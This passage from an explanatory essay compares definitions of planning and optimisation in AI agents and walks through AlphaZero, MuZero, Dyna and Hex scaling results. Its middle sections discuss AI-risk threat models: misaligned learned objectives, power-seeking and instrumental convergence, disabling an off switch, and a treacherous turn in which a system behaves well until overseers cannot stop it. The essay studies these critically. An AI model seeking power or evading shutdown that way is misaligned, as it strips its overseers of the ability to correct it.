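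The same critic thought that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that something close to search probably happens inside them. Someone else replied that a model could learn rules of thumb that produce the same behaviour. That is correct, since even a lookup table could produce it. But it doesn't refute the critic's point about architecture, because a network without visible loops may still be searching.

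DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer who summarised Millidge's post, treats direct and amortised optimisation as two ends of a spectrum, because sophisticated agents, including humans, use both. Millidge also expects agents to mix the two. AlphaGo uses networks to guide which moves it searches and to estimate how good the resulting positions are, and people tend to act on habit in familiar tasks but plan when a task is new and important. These mixtures show that whole agents need not fall into two groups, but the two forms of optimisation could still differ in kind, just as the petrol engine and electric motor in a hybrid car are different machines. The distinction applies more naturally to the processes inside an agent than to the agent itself.

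### Search against an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Planning algorithms meet this definition, as do the learning algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training.

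On this view, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Behaviour alone would be a poor guide, because any system behaves as if it were pursuing some objective, such as "1 if the actions are the ones the system in fact takes, and 0 otherwise". A bottle cap scores perfectly on this objective, but so does every other system, so a definition that relied on such objectives would make everything an optimiser.

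Hubinger and colleagues care about the internal objective because it may differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. If it is an optimiser, its objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and either would produce a perfect score in training. In a maze with blue doors and some other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the wrong things. Hubinger and colleagues also compare plants, which carry out routines that evolution selected, with humans, who search for ways to reach their own goals and so do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. They warn that this analogy would fail if examined closely.

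On this definition, a trained network can be a planner. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as one example, because its designers built a tree search into the calculation it uses to value actions. Networks are harder to classify when training may have produced a search that nobody designed. The objective might be spread over millions of parameters, so it is unclear what counts as representing it explicitly, or what counts as searching. A language model set to output its most probable next word picks the highest-scoring item from a list, and one commenter on DragonGod's summary asked how this differed in principle from direct optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimisers, although many of them also end by picking the label with the highest score. Their definition must therefore require more than a final comparison of scores, but they give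 no exact threshold.

They are also unsure how much depends on search. They are ultimately worried about a system that pushes the world steadily toward a coherent but unsafe goal. They assume search provides enough structure to expect coherent goals, but admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

### Where the four criteria disagree

The same commenter found it hard to tell a direct optimiser from an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define it. The two notions differ, although they overlap heavily because most programs that optimise for the case at hand do so by searching. For example, the learning algorithm that trains an amortised policy searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. That makes it an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the policy it produces does no direct optimisation.

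Comparing a few simple agents shows that all four criteria are distinct. One is a noughts and crosses program that searches every continuation to the end of the game. Another is a throwing machine that hits a target at distance d by solving sin 2θ = gd/v² for the launch angle θ, where v is the launch speed and g is gravitational acceleration (ignoring air resistance). A third is a robot that runs a network on many slightly altered copies of one camera image to estimate its distance from a wall, averages the estimates, and brakes if the average is below a fixed limit.

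| System | Does more than retrieve stored answers | Decides better with more time | Optimises for the case at hand | Searches by an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's conversation machine | no | no | no | no |
| AlphaGo's network alone | yes | no | not by design | not by design |
| Averaging robot | yes | yes | no | no |
| Throwing machine | yes | no | yes | no |
| Noughts-and-crosses program | yes | no | yes | yes |
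| AlphaGo with tree search | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The noughts-and-crosses program fails Garfinkel's test because it already plays perfectly, so more time cannot improve its decisions. He could repair the test by asking whether *less* time would make the decisions worse. But the averaging robot would still pass, even though it never considers what would happen if it braked. The throwing machine finds the angle that minimises its miss, as direct optimisation requires, but it uses a formula and doesn't compare alternatives.

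All four criteria separate AlphaGo with tree search from the conversation machine, which may be why people often treat the criteria as a single distinction. For systems between these two, a result about one criterion doesn't carry over to the rest. For example, a network that plays no better with more time might still be searching to a fixed depth, and a network that does play better might, like the robot, only be averaging out its errors.

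## The view that planning is a matter of degree

Some writers doubt that planning can be captured by yes-or-no criteria like the four that separate AlphaGo from a lookup table. People plan a holiday more thoroughly than a trip to the corner shop, and there is no obvious point between the two at which planning stops. On this view, agents plan to a greater or lesser extent, but it is hard to say what varies. Candidates include the quality of an agent's simulations, its freedom to try out options before committing to one, and the number of options it evaluates. How agents rank often depends on which of these is used.

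### Simulation that affects the output

Under the looser definition Carlsmith used in the exchange with Garfinkel, an agent plans if something like a simulation occurs inside it and helps, in the right way, to determine its output. He didn't say what the right way was, but the definition needs some qualification of that kind. If a program's simulations overheated its processor and the machine shut down, the simulations would have caused the shutdown, but the program wouldn't have planned it.

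The definition doesn't require a visible search or extra time, so a single forward pass could meet it. The early layers of a chess network might work out the likely replies to a few moves, and later layers might choose a move on that basis. Carlsmith claimed only that this was possible in principle. (Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead within one pass of a chess network.)

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) compares behaviour with a standard case to judge how much planning it involves. The standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. How closely other behaviour resembles this depends on such things as how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are. Pulling a hand off a hot stove resembles it very little. But he warns that all complex thought consists of simple steps, so finding that a behaviour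 is made of if-then rules doesn't show how closely it resembles planning a trip.

He counts AlphaGo as a planner, along with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. He does not count thermostats or forest fires. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, is a planner, because it carries out long and flexible strategies but may not represent their long-term consequences. Writing a business plan on request does not make a language model a planner, since the model hasn't used the plan to choose its own actions.

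*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets a slightly different threshold from the one Carlsmith gave Garfinkel. A system meets it by being close enough to a planner to justify predicting its behaviour in the same way, with no specific constraints on its algorithm. A table of all a planner's choices would justify the same predictions, so it arguably meets this threshold, but it fails the definition from the exchange because it simulates nothing when it acts. The difference matters little for such tables, which nobody can build, but it matters for trained networks, because their behaviour is much easier to observe than any simulations they may run.

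### The same input twice

Carlsmith proposed a test to separate his notion of planning from Garfinkel's. An agent receives an input, runs its simulations and answers, then receives the same input again. The test is whether the second answer could be better because of the simulations the agent ran the first time. Carlsmith doesn't require this of a planner, but he thought Garfinkel did, because he understood Garfinkel to mean that simulation must leave the agent with a different and better policy.

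The short-sighted corridor program looks only two steps ahead and keeps pushing against the left wall. Every push leaves it on square 1, so its own behavior puts it through this test. If it erases its simulations after each move, it never improves. If it instead keeps the four two-step sequences it has simulated and extends each by two steps on its next turn, it has all 16 four-step sequences. One of these ends at the feeder, so the program goes right. Both versions plan by Carlsmith's definition, but only the version that keeps its simulations passes the test.

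The test doesn't quite capture Garfinkel's description of planners, though. He said that they can improve a decision by thinking for longer, and the forgetful program can do that. If it looks four steps ahead on its first turn, it goes right at once. Even AlphaGo with tree search, Garfinkel's own example of a planner, would fail the test if it discarded its search tree after each move. So an agent can benefit from extra time without remembering anything it worked out. People usually do both, as Carlsmith observed, since someone who thought about a problem yesterday tends to do better on it today.

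Passing the test doesn't give an agent a new agent function, because an agent function already takes whole histories as input. The program that keeps its work has the same agent function throughout, even though it goes left on square 1 at first and right later.

### Trying options and acting once

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* starts from Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which requires an internal search. He thinks people use "optimiser" for two different things. A *selection process* can try any option in its search space and get feedback on it before trying another, and only its final output counts. Many training algorithms work like this. A *control process* follows a single path through the world, and each action affects both its success and its later choices. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot hit several targets and then choose the best.

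The contrast affects how one measures an optimiser's power. A common measure is how small a target the process hits within a space of possibilities. From square 3 of the corridor, the simulating program chooses among 16 sequences of moves, only one of which collects three units of food, so it hits a target of one in 16. The table-reader walks the same path but never had 16 sequences to choose from. Anyone who credits it with hitting a target of one in 16 has to supply the other 15 sequences themselves, and could have supplied a different set.

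A system can be both a selector and a controller. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back its moves in the real game, but it selects each move by searching a model of the board. Demski judges it as a selector by how good its chosen move is according to the model, and as a controller by how well it does in the actual game. The search itself also involves control, because the program must decide which line to examine next and can't recover time spent on a bad one. Plants, at the other extreme, achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent search, and Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before search appears.

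The most natural scale is how difficult it is to evaluate options. If evaluation takes almost no effort, an agent can check every option and take the best. As evaluation gets harder, the agent can check fewer options and depends more on getting its first choice right, until it is purely a controller. Demski finds this scale incomplete, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer gets flawless feedback and is still a controller. He also considers whether control is the case where earlier choices change later ones, but a row of slot machines with fixed odds is a counterexample. Playing one machine doesn't alter the others, yet he regards this as a control problem because every play wins or loses real money. He remains somewhat confused by the distinction and suggests that it may classify ways of analysing a system rather than systems themselves.

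### Counting candidates

The post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* adapts Demski's notion of selection into a scale based on counting candidates. A search evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best, and a program is more "search-like" the more candidates it evaluates. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, is near the search-like end. In the discussion below the post, its author puts Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, at the other end. Given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, elimination adds the equations to get 2x = 4, so x = 2 and y = 1, without trying any candidate values. A program that tested every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9 would find the same answer after at most 100 candidates, and would count as a search.

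A* itself shows what is awkward about the count. At each step it extends the partial route with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled to reach square n and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. Suppose the goal is ten squares due east on an open grid, with moves in four directions. If h is always zero, the algorithm spreads out evenly and examines all 181 squares within nine steps of the start before it reaches the goal. If h is exact, it examines ten. The better-informed program finds the same route for the same purpose, but the count makes it much less of a search.

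John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher whose views the post criticises, objected that enumerating actions and evaluating their consequences is "brute force search". He defined a search procedure as one that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He argued that more advanced procedures rely less on enumeration, and that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. The post's author agreed about people, saying they might evaluate a few dozen possibilities directly, and concluded that human problem-solving is not very search-like.

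Another commenter thought Wentworth's definition was so broad that it included lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a few problems. This rules out any table someone could build, but not an imaginary one with an entry for every problem. The post's author conceded that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action and would be optimal control. A low count may therefore mean either that an agent hardly searches or that it searches extremely well.

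### A thermostat, a novice, an engine and a network

| Agent | Simulation affects the output | Better on the same input a second time | Selection or control | Candidates per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | control | none |
| Chess novice | yes | usually | control, with a little selection inside | a few |
| Tree-search engine | yes | only if it keeps its search | control, with much selection inside | tens of thousands or more |
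| Trained chess network, one pass | possibly | no | control, perhaps with selection inside | unknown |

The thermostat does no planning on any of these accounts, but the ranking of the others depends on the scale. The engine considers far more candidates than the novice; AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions before a move, according to the discussion of inner search. The novice scores higher on the repeated-input test than any engine that clears its memory. She also scores higher on flexibility, one of Carlsmith's dimensions, because she can plan her journey home from the chess club, whereas the engine's model covers only the board. If she improves until good moves occur to her immediately, she will consider fewer candidates, and it is unclear whether she will then be planning less or planning more efficiently.

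The network is hard to classify without looking inside it. Even if it outputs a score for each of thirty legal moves, it may not work out what would follow from them. If it does, it plans by Carlsmith's definition, but it would still fail the repeated-input test because its parameters are fixed and it carries nothing over from one pass to the next.

### Human planning as a set of learned behaviours

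Carlsmith takes human planning as his clearest case, but Elias Schmied thinks that what people call planning is a collection of separate behaviours that they learn from one another. Many people assume that an intelligent agent's reflexes generalise into heuristics and its heuristics into a general ability to plan, but Schmied thinks this doesn't happen in humans.

Schmied discusses an example from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who describes someone planning to order a cake as the brain planning with its world model. Schmied suspects that the person has merely learned to associate thoughts of food with ordering it far ahead. He likes cake himself but has never thought of ordering food a week in advance. He also asks how a brain could learn from experience that ordering brings food, when the reward comes a week after the action. Similarly, he argues, students near the end of school look at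 colleges largely because that is normal. In his view, people appear goal-directed because they imitate those who succeed, so cultures have accumulated habits that happen to serve goals.

Schmied's evidence is mostly introspection, and he presents the idea as a rough sketch. He makes a good case that the plans that occur to someone depend on what she has learned from other people, but he doesn't show that she simulates nothing once a plan has occurred to her. A chess novice learns from her teacher to ask what her opponent will do next, but she still has to imagine the reply. Inventions are also difficult for the account to explain. As one participant in the debate about inner search remarked, people built steam engines without generations of breeding better steam-engine engineers. Schmied could answer that the engineers inherited many useful habits, but someone still had to combine them in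 a way nobody had taught.

If Schmied is right, there is less reason to expect training to lead an AI system to a simple, general core of planning. He is therefore less worried that a system will develop sophisticated planning without its developers noticing.

### Noticing the advantage of power

Carlsmith is interested in simulation because of his argument about AI risk. He is concerned with planners that are highly capable and *strategically aware*, meaning that their models represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo plans but has no such awareness. Carlsmith argues that if a strategically aware planner has objectives its designers didn't intend, we should expect by default that it will seek power in some circumstances, because power helps with almost any objective. This is his version of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different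 goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

He suggests thinking of power as having options. Suppose an agent is equally likely to prefer any of four outcomes, and one action keeps three of them open while another keeps only the fourth. The first action keeps the agent's favourite available three times out of four, whether or not the agent works this out.

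Learned habits could therefore exploit it too. Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning: if a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complex circumstances, and its behaviour generalises to a new one where power would help to bring about that outcome, one should expect it to seek power. He describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to lock ramps in place before the seekers could use them, although they were rewarded only for staying hidden. It isn't clear how much planning the agents did. The experiment shows that training can teach agents to control resources, but nobody was trying to discourage them from doing so.

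Carlsmith finds the argument strongest where an agent uses a model of the world to pursue its goals and notices that power would help. An agent acting from learned habit favours actions like those that succeeded in training, whereas an agent that simulates outcomes can choose an action it has never tried. If developers penalised every attempt to gain power that they observed, they would weaken any habit of seeking power, but a planner might still find a method that nobody had penalised.

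Training might also teach a planner not to consider such plans. Garfinkel compared this with people, who rarely consider murder as a means to their ends. Carlsmith replies that murder rarely serves people's ends, and that those whose ends it would serve consider it more often. He thinks it possible, but delicate, to produce a planner that has the relevant knowledge and would benefit from power but consistently overlooks this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects instead that the argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. Showing that more power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

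### Whether training produces search

The argument from simulation applies only if AI systems simulate. Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect search in particular, because training tends to favour simple solutions and a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a short program may take a very long time to run, while a network can do only a fixed amount of computation. Its example is a network with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search would use computation that could have gone into better heuristics. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where search takes little computation compared with the alternatives.

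This is a reasonable objection to expecting brute-force search, but it applies less to simulating a few well-chosen options. Carlsmith expects developers to want planners anyway, because planning is useful in new and complex environments that allow little trial and error. He acknowledges, against his own view, that people have often claimed AI would need some human ability to do a task that humans do with it, and he thinks such claims have a poor record.

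### More time to think

Garfinkel's criterion raises a different concern, that a planner can become more capable without retraining. In the version of the corridor with a crumb on square 1, a program that starts from square 2 and looks two steps ahead goes left for the crumb. If it looks three steps ahead, it finds the feeder and goes right. Someone who had tested it only at two steps would have predicted the wrong move at three, although its model and goal had not changed.

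Carlsmith shared this concern, but he pointed out that how easily someone can increase a system's capability doesn't depend on whether the system retains the results of its simulations. A planner that retains nothing may have an adjustable search depth, while one that improves its own policy may have no accessible setting, because its search is controlled somewhere inside an opaque network. He thought retention was dangerous for another reason, since it lets a system change its behaviour without new data. He saw this as part of a wider concern about systems that keep learning after deployment.

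### A dangerous answer from a model without goals

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story meant to show that danger doesn't depend on an agent's design. A company has built a very capable language model that has no wants and no memory between passes. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The user doesn't run the program, but Veedrac imagines that if he did, copies of it might improve one another until they amounted to a powerful agent.

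The model gives this answer because its training made it good at finding effective answers, and an agent is an effective way to get paperclips. The title therefore means that strong optimisation is the danger and agents are how it does harm. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, since it could recommend calling a different model.

The story illustrates a possibility but is not evidence that it is likely. The program is plausible enough, but its growth into a self-improving system is conjecture, and Veedrac's conclusion that all models will eventually kill people through agents goes far beyond that. One commenter gave the example of an extremely precise measurement, where the optimised output is only a number on paper. Someone conceded in reply that such outputs are safe, but attributed this to how little room the domain leaves for optimisation. That seems right, and it means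 the danger depends on both how much an output can affect and how well optimised it is.

The story also probably contains a planner. Veedrac says the model "conceived of what the result of the program would be" before writing it, which sounds like planning within the model by Carlsmith's definition. The program then lists ideas and tries them out, so the model and program together plan on almost any account. Carlsmith allows that connected systems may form a planner even if none of them plans individually.

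### Which arguments depend on which definition

If planning means simulation that affects the output, Carlsmith's argument applies to every planner with the relevant goals and knowledge, even a network that simulates within a single pass and has no tree search. Garfinkel's concern would not apply to every planner, because a network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to use more time.

If a planner must instead get better with more time, Garfinkel's concern holds almost by definition. But a network that isn't a planner in this sense could still recognize that power would help. The same is true if planners must pass the repeated-input test. Carlsmith imagines developers who build a series of harmless planners and then train one with better simulations. On a particular input, the new planner might recognize that power would help and act on this the first time, without having retained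 anything from earlier rounds.

The number of candidate plans matters less to these arguments than it may appear. An agent that compares only two plans can discover the benefit of power if one of them involves disabling its off switch. The post on inner search does suggest that, at a given level of capability, search is more likely than control to generalise in catastrophic ways. But its author calls this an intuition and thinks that both could be lethal at high enough capability. Demski draws a narrower conclusion, cautioning that nobody understands such systems well. He writes that a controller without internal selection might be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it.

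Veedrac's claim about strong optimisation and the possibility of power-seeking habits don't involve planning, so neither depends on how planning is defined. Thorstad's objection to Carlsmith doesn't depend on the definition either, because one can accept that a system plans, in any sense, and still deny that its goals would lead it to seek as much power as Carlsmith suggests.

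## What explicit rollouts do, and how much training they can replace

Researchers can measure how much rollouts change a planning agent's decisions, whether planners differ from reactive agents in kind or only in degree. Board games are convenient for this because an experimenter can switch off a program's search and leave everything else unchanged. Much of the evidence comes from two DeepMind programs, AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching with the actual rules. MuZero runs nearly the same search on a model it has learned.

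### One decision by tree search

Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search. "Monte Carlo" refers to the random moves that older versions used to finish each simulated game. The current position is the root of a tree, each legal move is a branch, and each simulation normally adds one new position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network as a function that takes a position and returns a probability for each move, called its *prior*, and a value that estimates how the game will end. For each move in the tree, the program also stores N, the number of simulations that passed through it, and Q, the average value those simulations returned.

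A simulation starts with *selection*. From the root, the program repeatedly follows the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the network's prior for the move, N_total is the number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move is visited more. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, replaces c with a slowly growing logarithmic term. With the paper's settings, this term rises from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations, so treating it as constant makes little difference.

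Selection ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program then adds that position, a step called *expansion*. AlphaZero works out the new position from the rules, while MuZero applies its learned model to a list of numbers that need not correspond to any board. In the *evaluation* step, the network supplies priors and a value for the new position. The program uses that value instead of playing on to the end of the game.

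In the *backup*, the program carries this value back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average becomes

Q ← (N·Q + G) / (N + 1)

where G is the new estimate. In a board game, G is just the value of the new position, seen from the side of whoever made the move. In other settings it also includes any rewards along the way. A move with two visits and an average of 0.3 that receives an estimate of 0.6 ends up with an average of 0.4.

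When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose the network gives a capture a prior of 0.8 and a quiet retreat a prior of 0.2. Every simulation through the capture returns 0.1 and every simulation through the retreat returns 0.6, so the prior favors the move that the network's own later estimates rate lower. Assume that c is 1, unvisited moves have a Q of 0, and the move with the higher prior wins the opening tie.

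| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of retreat | Move tried | Visits afterwards (capture, retreat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | capture | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | capture | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.28 | capture | 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | capture | 4, 0 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | capture | 5, 0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.45 | retreat | 5, 1 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.84 | retreat | 5, 2 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.78 | retreat | 5, 3 |
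| 9 | 0.48 | 0.74 | retreat | 5, 4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.72 | retreat | 5, 5 |
| 11 | 0.52 | 0.71 | retreat | 5, 6 |

On simulation 6, for example, the capture scores 0.1 + 0.8 × √5 / 6 ≈ 0.40 and the retreat scores 0.2 × √5 ≈ 0.45. A program that stopped after five simulations would never have tried the retreat. After six, the retreat has the better average but only one visit, so the program would still capture. The retreat takes the lead in visits only after eleven simulations. The capture's bonus keeps growing with the total number of simulations, so the program tries it again on simulation 19.

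The network's parameters were the same throughout, so the improvement came from which positions the program applied them to. The prior is the network's estimate from the position on the board, and the 0.6 is its evaluation of a position that had not arisen. *Finding the Time to Think*, a 2026 paper on planning in real time, says that such a network gives a quick estimate but "never actually checks". Rollouts check the estimate by looking at positions that could follow.

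However, the check is only as reliable as the evaluations. If the 0.6 was wrong and the retreat lost the game, the search would have replaced a good first choice with a blunder. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps, because errors in individual evaluations tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree.

### Training on the results of the search

AlphaZero also uses its search to train the network. It plays games against itself, running 800 simulations for each move, and records what share of the visits each move received. After every game, Silver and colleagues adjust the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

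l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1), v is the network's predicted value, π(a) is the share of search visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's prior for that move. The squared term trains the network to predict results. The sum trains it to predict the visit shares its own search will produce, and the last term penalizes large parameters.

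In the example, eleven simulations produce visit shares of 5/11 and 6/11, or about 0.45 and 0.55. With the old priors, the middle term is about 0.98, and it reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the priors equal the visit shares. A network that learned this target would favour the retreat without any search. After 800 simulations, the retreat would have close to 95% of the visits, so the target would favour it much more strongly. The next search would start from better priors and could use its simulations on subtler questions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in MuZero, where search improves the training targets and training on them improves later searches.

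This resembles Nilsson's description of reactive designs as compilations of the designer's knowledge, except that here the knowledge comes from the agent's own searches. Acquiring it took a great deal of searching. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, using search to choose its moves. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks, so most of the hardware was used for playing games.

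### Simulating before the agent acts

An agent can also do all its simulating in advance. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, contrast decision-time planning with *background planning*, which uses a model to update a policy. Their classic example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991. A Dyna agent learns a model from its experience, uses it to simulate more experience, and learns from the real and simulated experience in the same way.

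The five-square corridor shows what simulated experience adds. Suppose an agent starts with a table of zeros and walks from square 1 to the feeder on square 5. After each step, it sets the score for that move to the food it received plus 0.9 times the best score available on the next square. For simplicity, only the first meal counts. The step from square 4 earns food, so moving right from there gets a score of 1. The earlier moves still score zero, because the squares they led to had only zeros when the agent passed through. An agent that learned only from real steps would have to walk the corridor again to improve those scores.

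A Dyna agent can learn from its model without moving. It simulates going right on square 3, arrives at square 4, and records 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Simulating the same move on square 2 gives 0.81, and on square 1 gives 0.73. After these three simulated steps, the agent will go right from every square if it follows its table.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea with neural networks. It learns a model of its environment, trains a policy on sequences generated by that model, and then uses the policy to choose actions without search.

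Once deployed, these agents are planners only if they still compare possible futures when they choose an action. AlphaZero does this when it uses its search. DreamerV3 imagines many futures during training but compares none when it chooses an action, so it isn't planning at decision time. If such an agent needs part of its model to keep track of things it can't currently see, it resembles Russell and Norvig's model-based reflex agent.

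Dyna is harder to classify. If an engineer freezes its table before deployment, it becomes the table-reader from the original corridor example. If it keeps simulating between moves, it may respond better the next time it meets the same situation, without any new experience. It then passes Carlsmith's repeated-input test. But it improves by rewriting its table, so it doesn't satisfy Garfinkel's condition that a planner can improve a decision without changing its learned parameters.

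*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats planning at decision time, training on simulated experience, and acting directly from a learned policy as complementary ways to use knowledge of the world. That seems right as engineering. The important difference for a designer is that a rollout during play concerns the situation the agent is in, while a rollout during training concerns one it might never meet.

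### An exchange rate in Hex

Garfinkel's discussion with Kokotajlo touched on what it takes to move rollouts from play to training. Garfinkel thought that a network could plan within one pass only if it had a huge number of layers. Another participant, apparently the essayist Gwern Branwen, replied that search helps less than people suppose, because much of the benefit comes from searching relatively few positions. He added that a network can be trained to replace search at a favourable rate, citing an experiment on the board game Hex.

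In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved about 2,800 snapshots from various points in training and had them play one another to rate them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

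Jones trained every network with a search of 64 positions, or *nodes*, per move. Jones then varied the search during play from 1 node to 512 for a selection of network snapshots on the 9×9 board, and found which combinations of training and search gave the same rating. Ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much computation during play, until the search was down to a single node.

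If C is the computation spent on training and K is the computation spent on each move, the combinations of equal strength roughly satisfy

K · C^1.18 = constant

because 10^1.18 ≈ 15. Doubling the training therefore cuts the thinking needed per move by a factor of about 2.3. For a network of fixed size, replacing a 64-node search entirely would take about 34 times the training, and replacing a 512-node search would take about 200 times.

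Like any amortised method, extra training saves compute overall only if the agent acts often enough. If the original training used as much compute as a million searches, training ten times as much adds the equivalent of nine million searches and saves 14/15 of a search on each move, so total compute is lower only after about 9.6 million moves.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much cheaper than computation in training, so he was surprised that one could easily substitute for the other. His explanation was that a search during play only has to find a good answer for one position, while training has to improve the network's answers over the whole range of positions.

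Jones's networks trained on the results of a 64-node search at every move, so the extra training included a great deal of extra search. He therefore measured how planning during training substitutes for planning during play, and calling this a trade between training and planning would be slightly misleading. The experiment doesn't show how well a network would do if it had never learned from a planner.

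The figure of fifteen for ten may also not hold in other games. The 9×9 board is small enough for a program to play perfectly, after which neither more training nor more search can improve its play. Larger networks also take longer to evaluate each node. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) compared the effect of training compute in Connect Four, Pentago and Jones's Hex. Connect Four and Pentago followed similar curves, but Hex had a different slope, possibly because of the game itself or because Jones varied the depth of his networks as well as their width. If the return on training varies between games, the exchange rate probably does too.

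The effect of search in Hex seems fairly regular. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's ratings of one small network at different search sizes, with the search used in training held fixed. The curve accurately predicted ratings at sizes left out of the fit.

### Removing the search from MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues instead asked which uses of search are responsible for MuZero's performance. They tested it on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. They scored each version from 0, the performance of an untrained network, to 100, the performance of the full MuZero program.

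A version that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute its learning targets, had a median score of 46.7. Using the full search to compute those targets raised the median to 68.5. Using the full search only to choose actions during training, which gave the network better experience to learn from, gave a median of 66.7. Doing both gave 90.3, and adding search during evaluation contributed the last 9.7 points.

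So search made most of its contribution before the final test. In a separate comparison that left out Go, switching off search in a fully trained MuZero lowered its performance by 7.4 points. More search didn't help much. With 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, median performance was 4.7 points below the normal program's, perhaps because errors in the learned model accumulate over long rollouts. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator improved performance by only about 2 points.

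These results support the claim that search during play adds little to performance, at least on most of the tasks. Shallow search was often enough during training too. Looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

The medians hide large differences, however. Search during evaluation was sometimes crucial, as in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum. The original MuZero experiments showed a similar contrast. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained program up to 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it played as well with its learned model as with a perfect simulator throughout that range. Across the Atari games, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played them well with a single simulation, which amounts to acting on the raw policy, and the researchers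 concluded that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

The policy probably could not have learned as much without any search to learn from. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with one that used no search. The resulting agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

Hamrick and colleagues also found a case in which search was harmful. When they replaced the usual tree search with *breadth-first search*, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper, performance collapsed. This happened even with a perfect simulator, so model errors weren't the cause. They attribute the collapse to the network having learned to evaluate the situations its own policy produces, which left its values unreliable for actions it would rarely take. Breadth-first search considers all of those actions and picks whichever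 has the highest estimate, even when that estimate is mistakenly high.

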